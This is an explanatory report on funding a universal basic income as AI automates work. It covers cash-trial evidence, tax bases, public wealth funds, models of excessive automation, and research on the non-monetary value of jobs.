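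Many supporters hoped for this result, and the long promise of payments makes it valuable evidence. But rural Kenyans often lack the money to buy stock or equipment, so a small sum can make their work far more productive. An American who already has a bank account and a choice of low-paid jobs may have less use for the money in that way. The money also came from foreign donors, so nobody in the villages had to pay taxes to fund it.

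### What a trial cannot reproduce

The modern American and German trials raised nobody's taxes, so they left out the substitution effect of a UBI funded by taxes on earnings.

The trials also make people richer than a tax-funded UBI would. Someone who earns $30,000 would gain only $6,000 from a UBI of $12,000 with a 20 per cent tax, but gained the full $12,000 in the OpenResearch trial. The trials provide no evidence about people who would lose money under such a plan, such as someone who earns $90,000, because nobody has run a trial that raised some people's taxes to pay others.

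The recipients were young and had low incomes, so the 4.1-point fall can't simply be applied to the whole workforce. Among them, those who started with higher incomes reduced their work more, and studies of lottery winners have found the same pattern.

A permanent payment could have a much larger effect than a temporary one. Three years at $12,000 a year comes to $36,000, while forty years comes to $480,000. A sensible person might keep a job through a three-year trial to have one afterwards, but quit if the payments were permanent. Young people might also choose different careers, or study for longer, if they could rely on an income for life.

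According to standard theory, people should spread a temporary windfall over the rest of their lives. Recipients in the OpenResearch trial should therefore have saved about 90 per cent of the money and spent only about $95 a month more than the comparison group. Vivalt and colleagues found that they spent most of it straight away. If people treat a temporary payment as ordinary income, their behaviour in a trial may be closer to their behaviour under a permanent payment than the theory implies. This finding doesn't show what recipients would do after ten years, but it weakens the claim that three-year trials are useless.

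Paying everyone would also change prices and wages. The German trial paid 107 people in a country of more than 80 million, so employers had no reason to change their offers. If a UBI gave millions of workers the bargaining power that Van Parijs expects, wages might rise, and higher pay would draw some people back into work. Landlords might also raise rents. Corinth and Mayhew point out that social norms could change too. A recipient who quits a job during a trial still has friends who are at work all day, but time off may be more attractive and less embarrassing when many other people have it.

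All 30 American trials ran at least partly during or soon after the pandemic, some while the government was sending money to nearly everyone. That makes them a doubtful guide to ordinary years, and perhaps a worse one to an economy in which AI is taking people's jobs.

If the forecast of mass automation came true, a fall in people's willingness to work would matter less, because the economy loses very little when a cleaner leaves a job that a machine could do for less. The 4.1-point fall in employment, the result that critics of a basic income quote most often, would then be a weaker objection.

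The trials provide little evidence on the more important question of how people live on a payment when they can't find work. In Illinois and Texas, the cash led about four in every hundred recipients to choose not to work, so the averages for happiness and health mostly describe people whose employment did not change. Most German recipients had a wage as well as the €1,200 a month. Nobody in either trial had to accept the payment as a permanent replacement for a job they wanted to keep.

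## Who would pay: taxes, public wealth funds and shares in AI capital

Private donors could pay for the German trial because it had only 107 recipients. A government that wanted to pay everyone would need tax revenue or income from assets it owned.

### The cost of $1,000 a month

The United States has roughly 270 million adults, so paying each of them $1,000 a month would cost about $3.24 trillion a year. (Bourne's figure of $3.7 trillion is higher because it isn't limited to adults.) According to Reuters' *U.S. fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to US$1.99 trillion* (2026), the federal government collected $5.40 trillion and spent $7.40 trillion in the year to September 2026. Funding the payment would therefore require 60 per cent more revenue, without reducing the existing deficit. Lawder (2026), in *US starts 2027 fiscal year with record October budget deficit*, puts that deficit at 6.2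 per cent of GDP, which implies a GDP of about $32 trillion. The payment's gross cost would be about a tenth of GDP.

The tax rate depends on how much income the tax reaches. Suppose a new flat tax reaches $20.25 trillion, or $75,000 per adult on average. The government then needs a rate of 16 per cent, on top of existing taxes. The table divides adults into five groups of 54 million, with invented but plausible incomes:

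| Average income | New tax | Payment | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $1,600 | $12,000 | +$10,400 |
| $30,000 | $4,800 | $12,000 | +$7,200 |
| $50,000 | $8,000 | $12,000 | +$4,000 |
| $85,000 | $13,600 | $12,000 | −$1,600 |
| $200,000 | $32,000 | $12,000 | −$20,000 |

The three poorer groups gain a total of $1.17 trillion, and the two richer groups lose the same amount. The other $2.07 trillion of the tax goes back to the people who paid it. So the net transfer is only 5.8 per cent of the taxed income, although everybody gives up 16 cents of each extra dollar they earn.

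According to Quartz's *AI is coming for our jobs*, Acemoglu wrote in 2019 that governments should avoid paying transfers to the people they tax. The equivalent negative income tax would avoid most of this circular flow without changing the net transfer or the 16 per cent rate.

A government could lower the rate by scrapping existing benefits, but Acemoglu calls replacing all other welfare with a UBI a "terrible idea", partly because people with severe health conditions could lose care they need. For the same tax to also close the government's current deficit, the rate would have to rise by another ten percentage points.

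### A tax system that depends on wages

The 16 per cent rate holds only if automation does not change the tax base. According to the Congressional Budget Office's *Monthly Budget Review for April 2026* (2026), individual income and payroll taxes brought in 85 per cent of federal receipts between October 2025 and April 2026. Some of that is tax on dividends and capital gains, but withholding, which comes mostly from people's pay, accounted for two-thirds of all receipts. Corporate income tax brought in 6 per cent, and receipts from it were 23 per cent lower than a year earlier.

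Wossnig (2026) notes in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* that taxes make up about a third of the cost of employing someone in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. If AI does the same job, the money instead becomes profit or a capital gain, which governments tax much less.

For example, suppose a country has an income of 100, of which 60 is wages taxed at 30 per cent and 40 is capital income taxed at 15 per cent. The government collects 24. Automation then raises total income to 120 but cuts wages to 36, leaving 84 as capital income. The government now collects 23.4, slightly less than before, even though the country is richer and more people need help. To collect 24 per cent of income again, it would have to raise the tax on capital income from 15 to about 21 per cent.

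Governments have several other things they could tax:

| Tax on | Who bears it | How people can avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Profits and other capital income | Shareholders, and also workers and customers if firms invest less | Moving profits or investment abroad |
| Wealth | Rich households | Undervaluing assets, hiding them or emigrating |
| Land | Landowners | Claiming that the value lies in the buildings |
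| Energy | Data centres, their customers and other energy users | Using more efficient chips or building abroad |
| Consumption | Everyone who spends, with poor people paying a larger share of their income | Saving, or spending abroad |
| Chips and robots | Owners of data centres and automated factories | Building abroad |
| Tokens | AI companies and their customers | Counting tokens differently or using foreign models |

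Capital can move more easily than workers, so Growiec and colleagues expect taxes on it to need international cooperation. The very rich may move less than people fear. Wossnig cites an estimate that each percentage point of wealth tax reduces the number of top wealth-holders in a country by about 2 per cent. A 2 per cent tax would then drive away about 4 per cent of them and leave most of the tax base in place. Patel worries more that a low rate would rise, as income tax did. Investors who expected that might invest less from the start.

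Taxes on land and energy could not raise enough by themselves, even though land can't be moved to avoid a tax. Growiec and colleagues cite an estimate that natural resources earn less than 5 per cent of national income. In the United States, that is at most $1.6 trillion, so even a tax that took all of it would cover only half the gross cost of a basic income of $1,000 a month.

A consumption tax has a much larger base. It takes a bigger share of income from poor people, who spend most of what they have, but an equal payment can reverse that. With a 10 per cent tax, someone who spends $20,000 pays $2,000 and someone who spends $200,000 pays $20,000. If both receive the same payment, the first person gains much more relative to their income. Growiec and colleagues cite a finding by Korinek and the economist Lee Lockwood that a constant consumption tax does not discourage investment. The tax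 would work poorly if AI systems used most of what the economy produced to build more machines, because nobody would consume that output.

Taxes on AI use have had the most attention in 2026. AI companies could reduce what they owe under a fixed charge per token without changing the service, because they decide how to divide text into tokens. Wossnig also reports an estimate that the price of a token has been falling about 200-fold a year. A charge of 10 cents on a million tokens that cost $1 is a 10 per cent tax. After a year at that rate, the tokens would cost half a cent and the same charge would be 20 times their price.

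A tax set as a percentage of the customer's bill avoids both problems, though customers could still switch to foreign models. But AI companies' revenue is far too small a base to fund a UBI. For a 3 per cent tax, the rate Amodei has suggested, to fund $1,000 a month for each American adult, that revenue would have to reach $108 trillion a year, more than three times US GDP.

### When capital earns nearly everything

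Growiec and colleagues compare these taxes in a single framework. They write the total income of a country's households as

income = (1 − τ*K*)(1 − ζ*K*) × *rK* + (1 − τ*H*) × *wH* + (1 − τ*AI*)(1 − ζ*AI*) × *pAI* + *T*

Here *rK* is the income from physical capital (including computers and robots), *wH* is wages, and *pAI* is the income from AI software. Each τ is a tax rate, each ζ is the share that foreigners own, and *T* is the UBI. The equation shows which policies can still work when wages shrink, because a tax on a term close to zero raises almost nothing.

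The paper says that a UBI by itself is neutral for inequality, because adding the same amount to everyone's income leaves the variance unchanged. That is true of the gap in dollars but misleading about relative incomes. If two people have $10,000 and $90,000 and each receives another $20,000, the gap is still $80,000, but the richer person now has less than four times as much as the poorer one, down from nine times. The Gini coefficient falls from 0.40 to 0.29. The paper's broader point is still sound, because a UBI's effect on inequality depends on who pays for it.

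A fixed payment would fall further behind as the economy grew, so Growiec and colleagues want to tie the payment to total output or to capital. While the labour share is falling, a payment tied to capital income grows faster than one tied to output. Suppose output doubles from 100 to 200 and capital income rises from 40 to 140. A payment worth a tenth of output would rise from 10 to 20, while one worth a quarter of capital income would rise from 10 to 35.

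A payment tied to output still needs funding. If a government promises the population a combined share *u* of total income without raising new taxes, every other term in the equation is divided by 1 − *u*. With *u* at 10 per cent, a 20 per cent tax on capital has the same effect as an 11 per cent tax, because the unfunded payment offsets part of the tax.

Growiec and colleagues consider a future in which AI can do every essential task and almost all income goes to the owners of computers and robots. They conclude that the government could reliably reduce inequality by taxing capital and paying out the revenue, or by spreading the ownership of capital more widely. Taxes on land, energy and consumption would help less. A token tax could help at first, because few people own AI companies, but it would eventually have no effect because AI software's share of income would approach zero.

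They also discuss a proposal to sell a limited number of permits for building computers and robots. Companies would bid for the permits before they built anything, and the state would divide the revenue equally among citizens. This has much the same effect as a tax on capital but is harder to evade, provided inspectors can find every large data centre.

The paper makes no numerical forecasts, and its result on token taxes depends on AI software becoming cheap. Wossnig instead assumes that the owners of the best models can keep charging well above cost. In his simulation, AI companies' licence fees amount to about an eighth of economic output, and he thinks the share could reach a quarter or more. If he is right, a tax that covers those fees will remain important.

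Neither paper can settle how much competition AI companies will face. In a conversation with Patel, Imas compared electricity, where most of the benefits went to the people and businesses that used it, with social media, where the profits went to the platforms. If free, openly available models stay only six to nine months behind the best ones, AI may be more like electricity.

### Why firms might automate too much

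A tax can also affect how many workers firms replace. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models an industry in which firms automate so much that they reduce their own profits. A firm that replaces a worker keeps the whole saving. The worker then has less to spend, but competitors lose most of those sales, so the firm has no reason to take their losses into account.

With the paper's illustrative figures, a task that costs $100 in wages costs $30 with AI, so a firm saves $70 by automating it. The displaced worker replaces 30 per cent of the lost pay and would have spent half of the remaining $70 in the industry, so the industry loses $35 in sales. If ten firms share those sales equally, the firm that automated the task loses $3.50 and the other nine together lose $31.50.

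Suppose also that the cost of fitting AI into the work starts at zero and rises by $1 with each further 1 per cent of tasks automated, because the remaining tasks are harder to automate. Each firm gains $66.50 before that cost, so it automates 66.5 per cent of its tasks. If all ten firms decided together, they would count the full $35 in lost sales and stop at 35 per cent. No firm can solve this by holding back, because it would give up its own savings and still lose sales when the others cut staff. With more firms, each bears a smaller share of the lost sales, so the problem gets worse.

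A UBI would give displaced workers more money to spend, which would raise sales throughout the industry. But firms would receive those extra sales whether or not they automated the next task. Each would still compare a saving of $70 with a loss of $3.50, and would still automate 66.5 per cent of its tasks. A tax on profits would not change this decision either. If the rate is 40 per cent, a firm keeps 60 per cent of whatever it gains by automating a task, so every task that was worth automating before the tax is still worth automating.

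Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that only a tax on each automated task fully solves the problem. In the example, the right tax is $31.50, the loss a firm imposes on its competitors. The tax would reduce the gain from automating a task to $35 before integration costs, and firms would stop automating at 35 per cent. The revenue could pay for retraining or a UBI, but only the tax would change the incentive to automate.

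A tax on automation would be hard to collect. A tax office could check payroll and purchasing records to see what a company had automated, but a new company that had never employed anyone would have no earlier jobs to compare against. Companies could also move the work abroad.

The result depends on strong assumptions. In the basic model, firms always produce the same quantity of goods, so a fall in spending lowers prices but not output. The paper measures losses in money, so if workers' incomes fall but the goods they buy also get cheaper, they lose less than the model suggests. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge, when discussing more productive AI, that their measure leaves out the gain from cheaper goods.

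The basic model also assumes that owners spend none of their profits in the industry. In an extension that drops this assumption, the problem disappears with the figures above if owners spend half their profits there. According to the paper, that is unlikely for a single industry. However, because the model covers only one industry, it leaves out the demand that owners create for other firms when they spend or invest their profits elsewhere. But it also leaves out the harm that layoffs in one industry do to sales in others.

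The model predicts too much automation only if displaced workers end up earning less. If they move to better-paid jobs, it predicts too little, because each firm ignores some of the benefit it creates for others.

### Would anyone be left to buy the products?

A more dramatic version of this argument is that automation could shrink the whole economy. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas imagines an island where 100 workers and ten owners live on fish and coconuts. Each owner wants only ten of each a day. If machines take over all the fishing and harvesting, the workers have no income, and the owners buy only 200 items a day between them. The machines could produce 10,000, so most of the machines stand idle.

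Imas then works out what it would take for this to happen in a modern economy. He assumes that workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar and owners spend 20 cents. Before automation, workers receive 60 per cent of income, so an extra dollar of income leads to 62 cents of spending on average. People also spend a fixed 38 regardless of income, which gives total output of 38 ÷ (1 − 0.62) = 100. If labour's share falls to 5 per cent, an extra dollar leads to only 23.5 cents of spending. Even if lower prices raise fixed spending to 40, output falls to 40 ÷ (1 − 0.235), or about 52.

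Imas doesn't expect this to happen. The calculation assumes that owners leave the rest of their money unused, but they could invest it. He told Patel that output would shrink only if owners reached a firm limit on what they wanted to buy and also stopped investing. Trammell objected that these conditions were very implausible, and Imas replied that he had worked them out to show this. Few investors would refuse to build more data centres once data centres could do everybody's work. Albrecht, in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, adds that technology companies are already spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres, which is the opposite of a collapse in demand.

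People also keep finding new things to want, such as air conditioning and foreign travel in the past and perhaps longer lives in the future. Imas expects governments to intervene before the economy shrinks. But he thinks weak demand could slow growth, especially if interest rates cannot fall far enough to encourage investment.

A temporary slump in spending is easier to imagine. Quartz reports that the top 10 per cent of American earners account for almost half of consumer spending. If AI displaced many highly paid professionals at once, spending could fall sharply before investment made up for it. A UBI of $12,000 would replace little of a $150,000 salary.

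In the long run, companies probably don't need a UBI to stay in business. Their owners could keep the economy growing by investing and selling to one another, even if people without capital had almost nothing. The case for paying those people therefore has to be based on fairness or need.

### Cash or ownership

A UBI can start as soon as a government has the money. Imas told Patel that a negative income tax would also provide an income floor from the day it became law, but that shares in companies would do little for someone who lost a job within six months. Like Bryson, he worries that a later government could stop a UBI when people had no other income.

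Alaska and Norway both use public wealth funds to turn oil into a lasting source of income. Alaska's constitution requires the state to put at least a quarter of its oil and mineral royalties into the Permanent Fund, which invests in shares, bonds and property. The state can spend the fund's earnings but not its principal, and since 1982 it has used some of the earnings to pay residents a yearly dividend. Norway puts the state's oil and gas revenue into a fund that invests only abroad. The government aims to spend about 3 per cent of the fund each year, in line with its expected return after inflation. That money goes into the ordinary budget, so Norwegians receive it as public services and lower taxes rather than as a dividend.

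Both governments started with oil that they already controlled. A government that wants shares in AI companies has to buy them or make the companies hand them over. Paying $12,000 a year to every American adult from a fund that pays out 4 per cent of its value would take $81 trillion, about two and a half times GDP. If the government instead invested $320 billion a year, or 1 per cent of GDP, and paid nothing out while the fund grew, a 4 per cent payout would eventually give each adult the following amounts:

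| Years of saving | Yearly payment if investments return 5% | Yearly payment if investments return 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $600 | $760 |
| 20 | $1,570 | $2,720 |
| 40 | $5,730 | $21,000 |

On these figures, which are in today's money and assume no population growth, a fund is a poor answer to mass unemployment in the next ten years, unless AI makes investments far more profitable than they have been. A fund could still be worth starting, because its returns would be highest in the scenario where people most needed the money.

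Making large companies transfer some of their shares to a public fund would be faster. Growiec and colleagues describe a plan in which each company's contribution could depend on its sales in the country, so that moving its headquarters abroad would not reduce what it owed. But this is a tax on existing shareholders, and investors who expected more transfers might put less money into new companies.

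Trammell thinks people should treat how to raise money and how to distribute it as separate questions. A government could use a broad tax to buy shares at the market price and give them to everyone, without singling out a company just because voters had heard of it.

Patel asked what would happen if people owned shares in Anthropic but an unknown robotics company made all the profits, and Imas agreed that this was a risk of giving people shares. Buying shares in the whole market would reduce that risk. An index fund would still miss private companies, but Trammell estimates that they make up well under 20 per cent of the total value of American companies, excluding the smallest ones, and he expects the leading AI companies to go public. An index fund should therefore capture most of the gains, though its value could fall sharply just when people needed income.

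A public fund doesn't fully solve the problem of political control. Alaska's governor vetoed about half of the dividend in 2016, and legislators have since argued over the amount almost every year. Accounts in people's own names would be harder for a government to cut. But they would have to start small. Putting $10,000 into an account for each American adult would cost $2.7 trillion, almost as much as a year of the UBI. A 4 per cent payout would provide each adult with $400 a year. After 20 years of growth at 5 per cent, with nothing taken out, the same payout rate would provide about $1,060 a year.

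People short of money might sell their shares, probably to wealthy investors. Growiec and colleagues therefore think people should not be able to sell or accumulate these holdings. But a share that its owner cannot sell is more like a state pension than ordinary property, because a government has to write the rules and could change them. It is therefore hard to design accounts that fully protect people from both losing their stake and political changes.

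Altman's idea of giving everyone a share of AI computing would have similar problems, and people's holdings would be less diversified. If all the AI computing in the United States rented for $1 trillion a year and the state divided it equally among adults, each would receive about $3,700 worth a year. Most people would have little use for that much computing and would sell it, so the policy would become a cash payment whose size depends on the price of computing.

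That price is hard to predict. Trammell says that the value of computation has halved every 18 months for decades as chips have improved. At that rate, a fixed amount of computing that rented for $1,000 a month would rent for $250 after three years. But Patel points out that an Nvidia H100 chip now costs more to rent than it did three years ago. A percentage of total capacity would be safer than a fixed amount, because the computing each person received would grow as companies built more data centres. Somebody would still have to pay for the chips, and people could use their share only as long as the companies running the data centres honoured it.

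### Wage insurance and incentives to keep staff

Before governments need to pay everyone, they could do more for people whose pay falls. *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI firms to Fund Universal Income* (Hogg, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals include wage insurance and tax incentives for companies that avoid layoffs. Under a typical wage insurance scheme, someone who loses a $60,000 job and takes one that pays $40,000 might receive half the difference for a limited time. Paying $10,000 a year to a million such people would cost $10 billion, about 0.3 per cent of the gross cost of paying every adult $1,000 a month.

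Wage insurance encourages people to accept a new job quickly and would help with the slow decline in pay that Imas fears. But it pays only people who find a new job, so it doesn't help those who remain unemployed. It also doesn't help graduates who have never had a wage to insure. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas add that it could discourage people from retraining for better work.

In their model, wage insurance also partly solves the problem of excessive automation. If displaced workers recovered 80 per cent of their lost income instead of 30 per cent, each automated task would cost the industry $10 in sales instead of $35. Firms would then automate 69 per cent of tasks, but the best level for them as a group would be 60 per cent. The gap would shrink from 31.5 percentage points to 9. However, firms would automate slightly more than before, because each layoff would reduce their sales by less.

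An incentive to keep staff would directly affect a firm's decision whether to automate. Paying the firm $31.50 for each task it leaves to a person has the same effect on that decision as charging it $31.50 for each task it automates. But the payment costs the government money, while the tax raises it. Most of the money would also go toward jobs that firms would have kept anyway. Suppose a company with 100 employees plans to dismiss ten, and a yearly credit of $5,000 per employee persuades it to keep five of them. The government then spends $475,000 a year on the 95 who remain, or $95,000 for each job saved.

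### Countries that host no AI companies

All of this is harder for a country that buys its AI from abroad. Suppose a British insurer dismisses its claims staff and pays an American AI company £100 to do the same work. The British government loses the tax on their wages. It can't tax the £100 as profit either, because the insurer counts it as a cost and the AI company's profit is in the United States.

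A wealth tax on British residents would not reach the American shareholders. Wossnig finds that taxes on corporate profits, robots and computing also miss most of this money. Britain could instead tax the AI company's sales to British customers, or withhold part of the licence fee before it leaves the country. A 20 per cent withholding tax would collect £20 from the insurer's payment. The AI company might raise its price in response, and British customers would then bear some of the tax.

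In Wossnig's simulation, foreign owners use their AI income to buy more of the importing country's businesses and eventually own about 70 per cent of its capital. If AI companies' share of output grows, the foreign owners end up with almost all of it. He presents these results as dependent on the model's assumptions, not as forecasts, but they show why a country could have a serious problem even if its inequality looked moderate. In the equation used by Growiec and colleagues, a larger foreign share can reduce inequality at home because the richest owners live elsewhere, but it also leaves less income for everyone at home.

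Trammell advises such countries to buy shares in the AI supply chain now, through a public fund or by helping citizens to invest. Norway already invests its oil money in foreign companies through such a fund. Trammell would combine this with training, in case AI advances slowly. Patel is doubtful about relying on training, because a weak education system is one reason some countries are poor.

But the countries that most need the money have little to invest. If a country with a yearly income of $2,000 per person invested 1 per cent of it each year at a 10 per cent annual return, it would have about $1,150 per person after 20 years. A 4 per cent payout would give each person $46 a year. Growiec and colleagues cite the historian Yuval Noah Harari's argument that full automation would require a global UBI, but no world government exists to tax the owners in one country and pay people in another.

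## What work is said to give people besides pay

In the standard economic model, people dislike work and do it only for the wage. If that were true, a basic income equal to someone's old salary would replace everything the job gave them. The cash trials couldn't test this because most participants with jobs kept them.

Many economists describe work quite differently in public. Susskind (2023), in *Work and Meaning in the Age of AI*, quotes David Autor's remark that work "gives people's lives structure and meaning", which allows other activities to do the same. Acemoglu has made a stronger claim, that good jobs give people purpose and redistribution does not. As Susskind points out, this makes a job necessary for a meaningful life. A claim of middling strength is that jobs are the main source of meaning for most people, though not the only possible one. Different evidence would count against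 each claim:

| Claim | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Work is one source of meaning | Workers report no more purpose than similar people who have the same income and no job |
| Work is the main source for most people | Most people put something else first, and lose little purpose when they lose a job |
| Nothing else can replace work | A large group of people live without jobs for years and report as much purpose as workers |

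The weakest claim is compatible with a UBI, since people could find meaning elsewhere. If the strongest claim is true, even a generous lifelong payment would leave people without something they need, and governments should try to preserve or create jobs.

Susskind notes that researchers define meaningful work in different ways, as work that serves a social purpose, uses a person's abilities or is enjoyable. A job in a sewage works might serve a social purpose without using the worker's abilities or being enjoyable.

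Surveys give little support to the claim that work gives people meaning. For *What Makes Life Meaningful?*, Pew Research Center asked 18,850 adults in 17 rich economies in 2021 what they found meaningful, fulfilling or satisfying in their lives, and let them answer in their own words. Family was the most common answer in 14 of the 17. Work was among the top three in most places, but the share who mentioned it ranged from 43 per cent in Italy to 6 per cent in South Korea, where at least half of the respondents named only one thing.

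Most people don't think of their job first, but they might still lose a lot without it. A father who thinks first of his children may depend on his job for the money to raise them and for some of his standing at home.

### Marienthal and the latent benefits of work

Marie Jahoda's theory of latent benefits grew out of a study she carried out with Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel in the early 1930s. They studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose flax mill had closed at the start of the Great Depression. By 1932, nobody had a job in three-quarters of the village's families.

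The villagers had much more time to read, yet they borrowed fewer library books. They left political parties and stopped going to cultural events. Men without work walked more slowly and stopped more often in the street. People could not recall anything worth mentioning from their free time.

The social psychologist Marie Jahoda distinguished a job's manifest purpose, earning a living, from five latent benefits: structured time, social contact, status, activity and shared purpose. She called them latent because employers provide them without intending to.

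Jahoda argued that jobs provide the five latent benefits because people need the wage, so they turn up and get the benefits whether or not they feel like it. She thought sport, television and self-improvement were good additions to a job but poor substitutes, because nothing compels people to do them. In her view, very few people could supply all five benefits for themselves every day. This less well-known part of her theory matters most for a basic income, because an unconditional payment deliberately removes the compulsion to work.

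*The need for work* tested part of this theory on a representative sample of 998 people in Germany. Employees reported more time structure, social contact, collective purpose and activity than unemployed people, students, homemakers and retirees. Even unskilled manual workers had more of these benefits than people without jobs. But employees had no clear advantage in status over people outside the labour force, which suggests that people lose status by being unemployed, not simply by having no job.

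The German result supports Jahoda's claim that jobs provide these things, but it doesn't show that people suffer without them. A retiree, for example, may have a less structured day and prefer it that way.

### Lost work or lost money

The psychologist David Fryer argued in 1986 that Jahoda had underestimated the importance of money. In his view, unemployment hurts people mainly by making them poor, which takes away their control over their lives and their ability to plan.

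The Marienthal study of unemployed Austrian workers can't separate the effects of losing work from those of losing pay, because the workers lost both at once. According to a description of *Marienthal*, the book about the study, the dole left them destitute as well as idle. A man who stopped going to cultural events may have done so because he had lost his sense of purpose or because he couldn't afford a ticket.

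Jahoda's theory predicts that people without a job will still deteriorate even if a UBI gives them a good income. Fryer's predicts that most of them will be fine, provided that they can rely on the money. In his account, a payment that a government might cut next year would help them less, because they still couldn't plan.

Peter Creed and Stuart Macintyre compared the two theories by surveying unemployed Australians. Financial strain was the best predictor of low wellbeing in their survey, according to *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026), a review by researchers at Google DeepMind. Lack of status, time structure and collective purpose also predicted it, while lack of social contact and regular activity did not. Both theories therefore seem partly right, with money mattering most.

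Creed and Macintyre surveyed people only once, so they can't rule out that depression made it harder for people to structure their days. Everyone in the study was unemployed, and few unemployed people receive as much as they used to earn. The study therefore can't show how people would feel if they still received their full wage.

Other research also casts doubt on the importance of the workplace for social contact. Chan and colleagues cite European studies in which unemployed people did not necessarily see less of their friends and family, but did take less part in clubs and expensive outings, largely because they were short of money. This doesn't contradict the German finding, since Jahoda meant contact with people outside one's own circle.

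The German cash trial provides some support for Fryer's view. Economics for Inclusive Prosperity links the trial's gains in wellbeing to recipients' feeling that they had more control over their lives. But nearly all the recipients had jobs, so they already had whatever latent benefits a job provides.

### Four goods that money cannot buy

Philosophers have tried to say more exactly what a good job offers. Gheaus and Herzog, in *The goods of work (other than money!)*, list four things:

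- excellence, which means developing a skill and accomplishing something with it;
- social contribution, or being useful to other people;
- community, the experience of doing something together with people who are roughly one's equals;
- social recognition, the respect of others.

A job can provide some of the benefits of work besides pay without the others. Gheaus and Herzog imagine a lonely gravedigger who knows that her work matters but gets no recognition or company from it, and a cheerful team that makes cheap decorations nobody needs.

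They accept that people can find these goods outside paid work, such as community in a choir or excellence in a hobby, but argue that people often lack the time. Most people have to work for a living, and it takes years to become good at something. Someone who works full-time and looks after children in the evening has few hours left for it, so in practice that person can find these goods only at work. No salary can make up for a job that doesn't offer these goods, because money can't buy them.

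Gheaus and Herzog conclude that access to the four goods is a matter of justice. They answer a possible free-market objection, that people can accept lower pay for a more rewarding job, by arguing that many workers have little choice and that the worst-paid jobs are often the least rewarding in other ways too.

Gheaus and Herzog's argument depends on jobs taking up most of people's time, and they say that shorter hours or a UBI would weaken it. It therefore does not support the claim that nothing can replace work. They also suggest that if governments can't distribute good jobs fairly, this might be a reason to introduce a basic income.

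But free time would not restore all four goods equally well. People can sing in a choir for their own pleasure, but they can contribute only if somebody needs what they do. *Good Work* criticises Gheaus and Herzog for underrating this, and argues that people mostly want work because they want part of their lives to be about the good of others. If so, machines that met everyone's needs would threaten contribution, the good that matters most.

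### The case against jobs

In a post for the IEET, a technology think tank, the philosopher John Danaher agrees that these goods are separable. But in his book *Automation and Utopia* (2019), he argues that work in its current form is bad for most people and that they should welcome its end. He says employers have too much power over how their staff live, jobs are becoming less secure, and work intrudes on evenings and weekends. He calls these problems structural because individuals can't escape them just by changing employer.

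New technology can make this worse. Susskind mentions closer surveillance of workers, more precise performance targets and shifts that employers schedule on demand. He also doubts that machines will take the boring tasks and leave people the interesting ones, because machines can already make medical diagnoses and design buildings, and many of the remaining tasks are in insecure, low-paid services.

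Danaher's complaints are mostly about how employers and governments organise work. Gheaus and Herzog accept many of the same complaints and want better jobs. Someone who thinks stronger unions or shorter hours could fix these problems has no reason to want paid work to end.

Another reply is that the machines that free people from jobs could also spoil what they do instead. Chan and colleagues call this worry an "achievement gap", and Danaher himself takes it seriously. Suppose a retired engineer spends ten years trying to design a cheap water filter for poor villages. If an AI system can produce a better design in an afternoon, the engineer may still enjoy the work, but the villages no longer need it.

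Automation is less of a problem for activities that people value for their own sake. People still find marathons worth running, for example, even though cars are faster. Danaher hopes that games and similar pursuits could give people enough to strive for. Games could plausibly provide excellence and community, but it's harder to see how they could replace the knowledge that other people depend on you.

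### How many workers find their jobs useless

In a 2013 essay and his 2018 book *Bullshit Jobs*, the anthropologist David Graeber popularized the claim that many jobs are pointless. He meant paid jobs so pointless or harmful that even the people doing them can't justify them, although they have to pretend they can. He thought such jobs were common in finance, corporate law, marketing and administration, and that their number was growing fast. If he was right, people who lose these jobs should lose little besides the wage.

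Graeber relied on a British poll in which 37 per cent of workers said their job did not make a meaningful contribution to the world, and on a Dutch poll with a similar result. From these and other figures he concluded that at least half of all work could disappear without making any real difference.

Soffia, Wood and Burchell (2022), in *Alienation Is Not ‘Bullshit’*, tested his claims with a survey that interviews workers across the European Union in their homes. Of almost 30,000 employees in 2015, only 4.8 per cent said that they rarely or never had the feeling of doing useful work. The share had fallen since 2005, when it was above 7 per cent. The jobs were also the wrong ones for Graeber's theory:

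| Occupation | Rarely or never feel useful, 2015 |
|---|---|
| Legal, social and cultural professionals | 1.3% |
| Business and administration professionals | 1.9% |
| Sales workers | 7.7% |
| Cleaners and helpers | 8.1% |
| Refuse workers and similar | 9.7% |
| Labourers in mining, construction, manufacturing and transport | 15.2% |

Much of the gap between 37 and 4.8 per cent comes from how the questions were worded. Making a meaningful contribution to the world is a high standard for a job in a shoe shop, but a tax lawyer may feel useful to a client and still doubt that society benefits. Soffia and colleagues cite a study by Robert Dur and Max van Lent that asked workers in 37 countries whether their job was useful to society, and only 8 per cent disagreed. Graeber's estimate therefore looks far too high even when the question suits his theory better.

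David Graeber was right that feeling useless at work goes with feeling bad. British workers who felt useless scored 49 out of 100 on a wellbeing scale, compared with 65 for the others, although low mood might also make people undervalue their work. Soffia and colleagues found that the feeling was most closely related to how managers behaved. Employees felt more useful if their boss respected them, if they could apply their own ideas and if they had time to do the job properly. Someone doing essential work, such as a refuse collector, can therefore feel useless if their supervisor treats them with contempt.

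Graeber wanted a UBI to free people from pointless jobs. Soffia and colleagues would rather see unions challenge bad management. A UBI might also help people with bad bosses by making it easier to quit, but recipients in the OpenResearch trial did not end up in better jobs.

### A society that expects everyone to have a job

Blue Rose Research asked 12,000 Americans to imagine a world in which robots and AI do almost all paid work, and 67 per cent said that people need jobs to have purpose and dignity. Ramamurti reports in *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work* that even among younger people and non-voters, fewer than 30 per cent welcomed the chance to pursue their own interests instead. Respondents also preferred a job guarantee to a UBI.

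This seems to clash with the Pew survey, in which about half of Americans mentioned family as a source of meaning and only about a third as many mentioned their career. But people may think that others need jobs more than they do, or that people need a job for self-respect even though it isn't what makes life worth living. Respondents also had to guess how they would feel in a world none of them had seen.

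Change Research's *Where Americans Stand on AI and the Workforce* (2026) asked voters what people should do to earn a living and feel they have a purpose if AI does more of the work. Many named other work, such as caring for people or a skilled trade, though mentioning earning a living in the question makes that answer more likely. Some questioned whether people should still depend on earned income.

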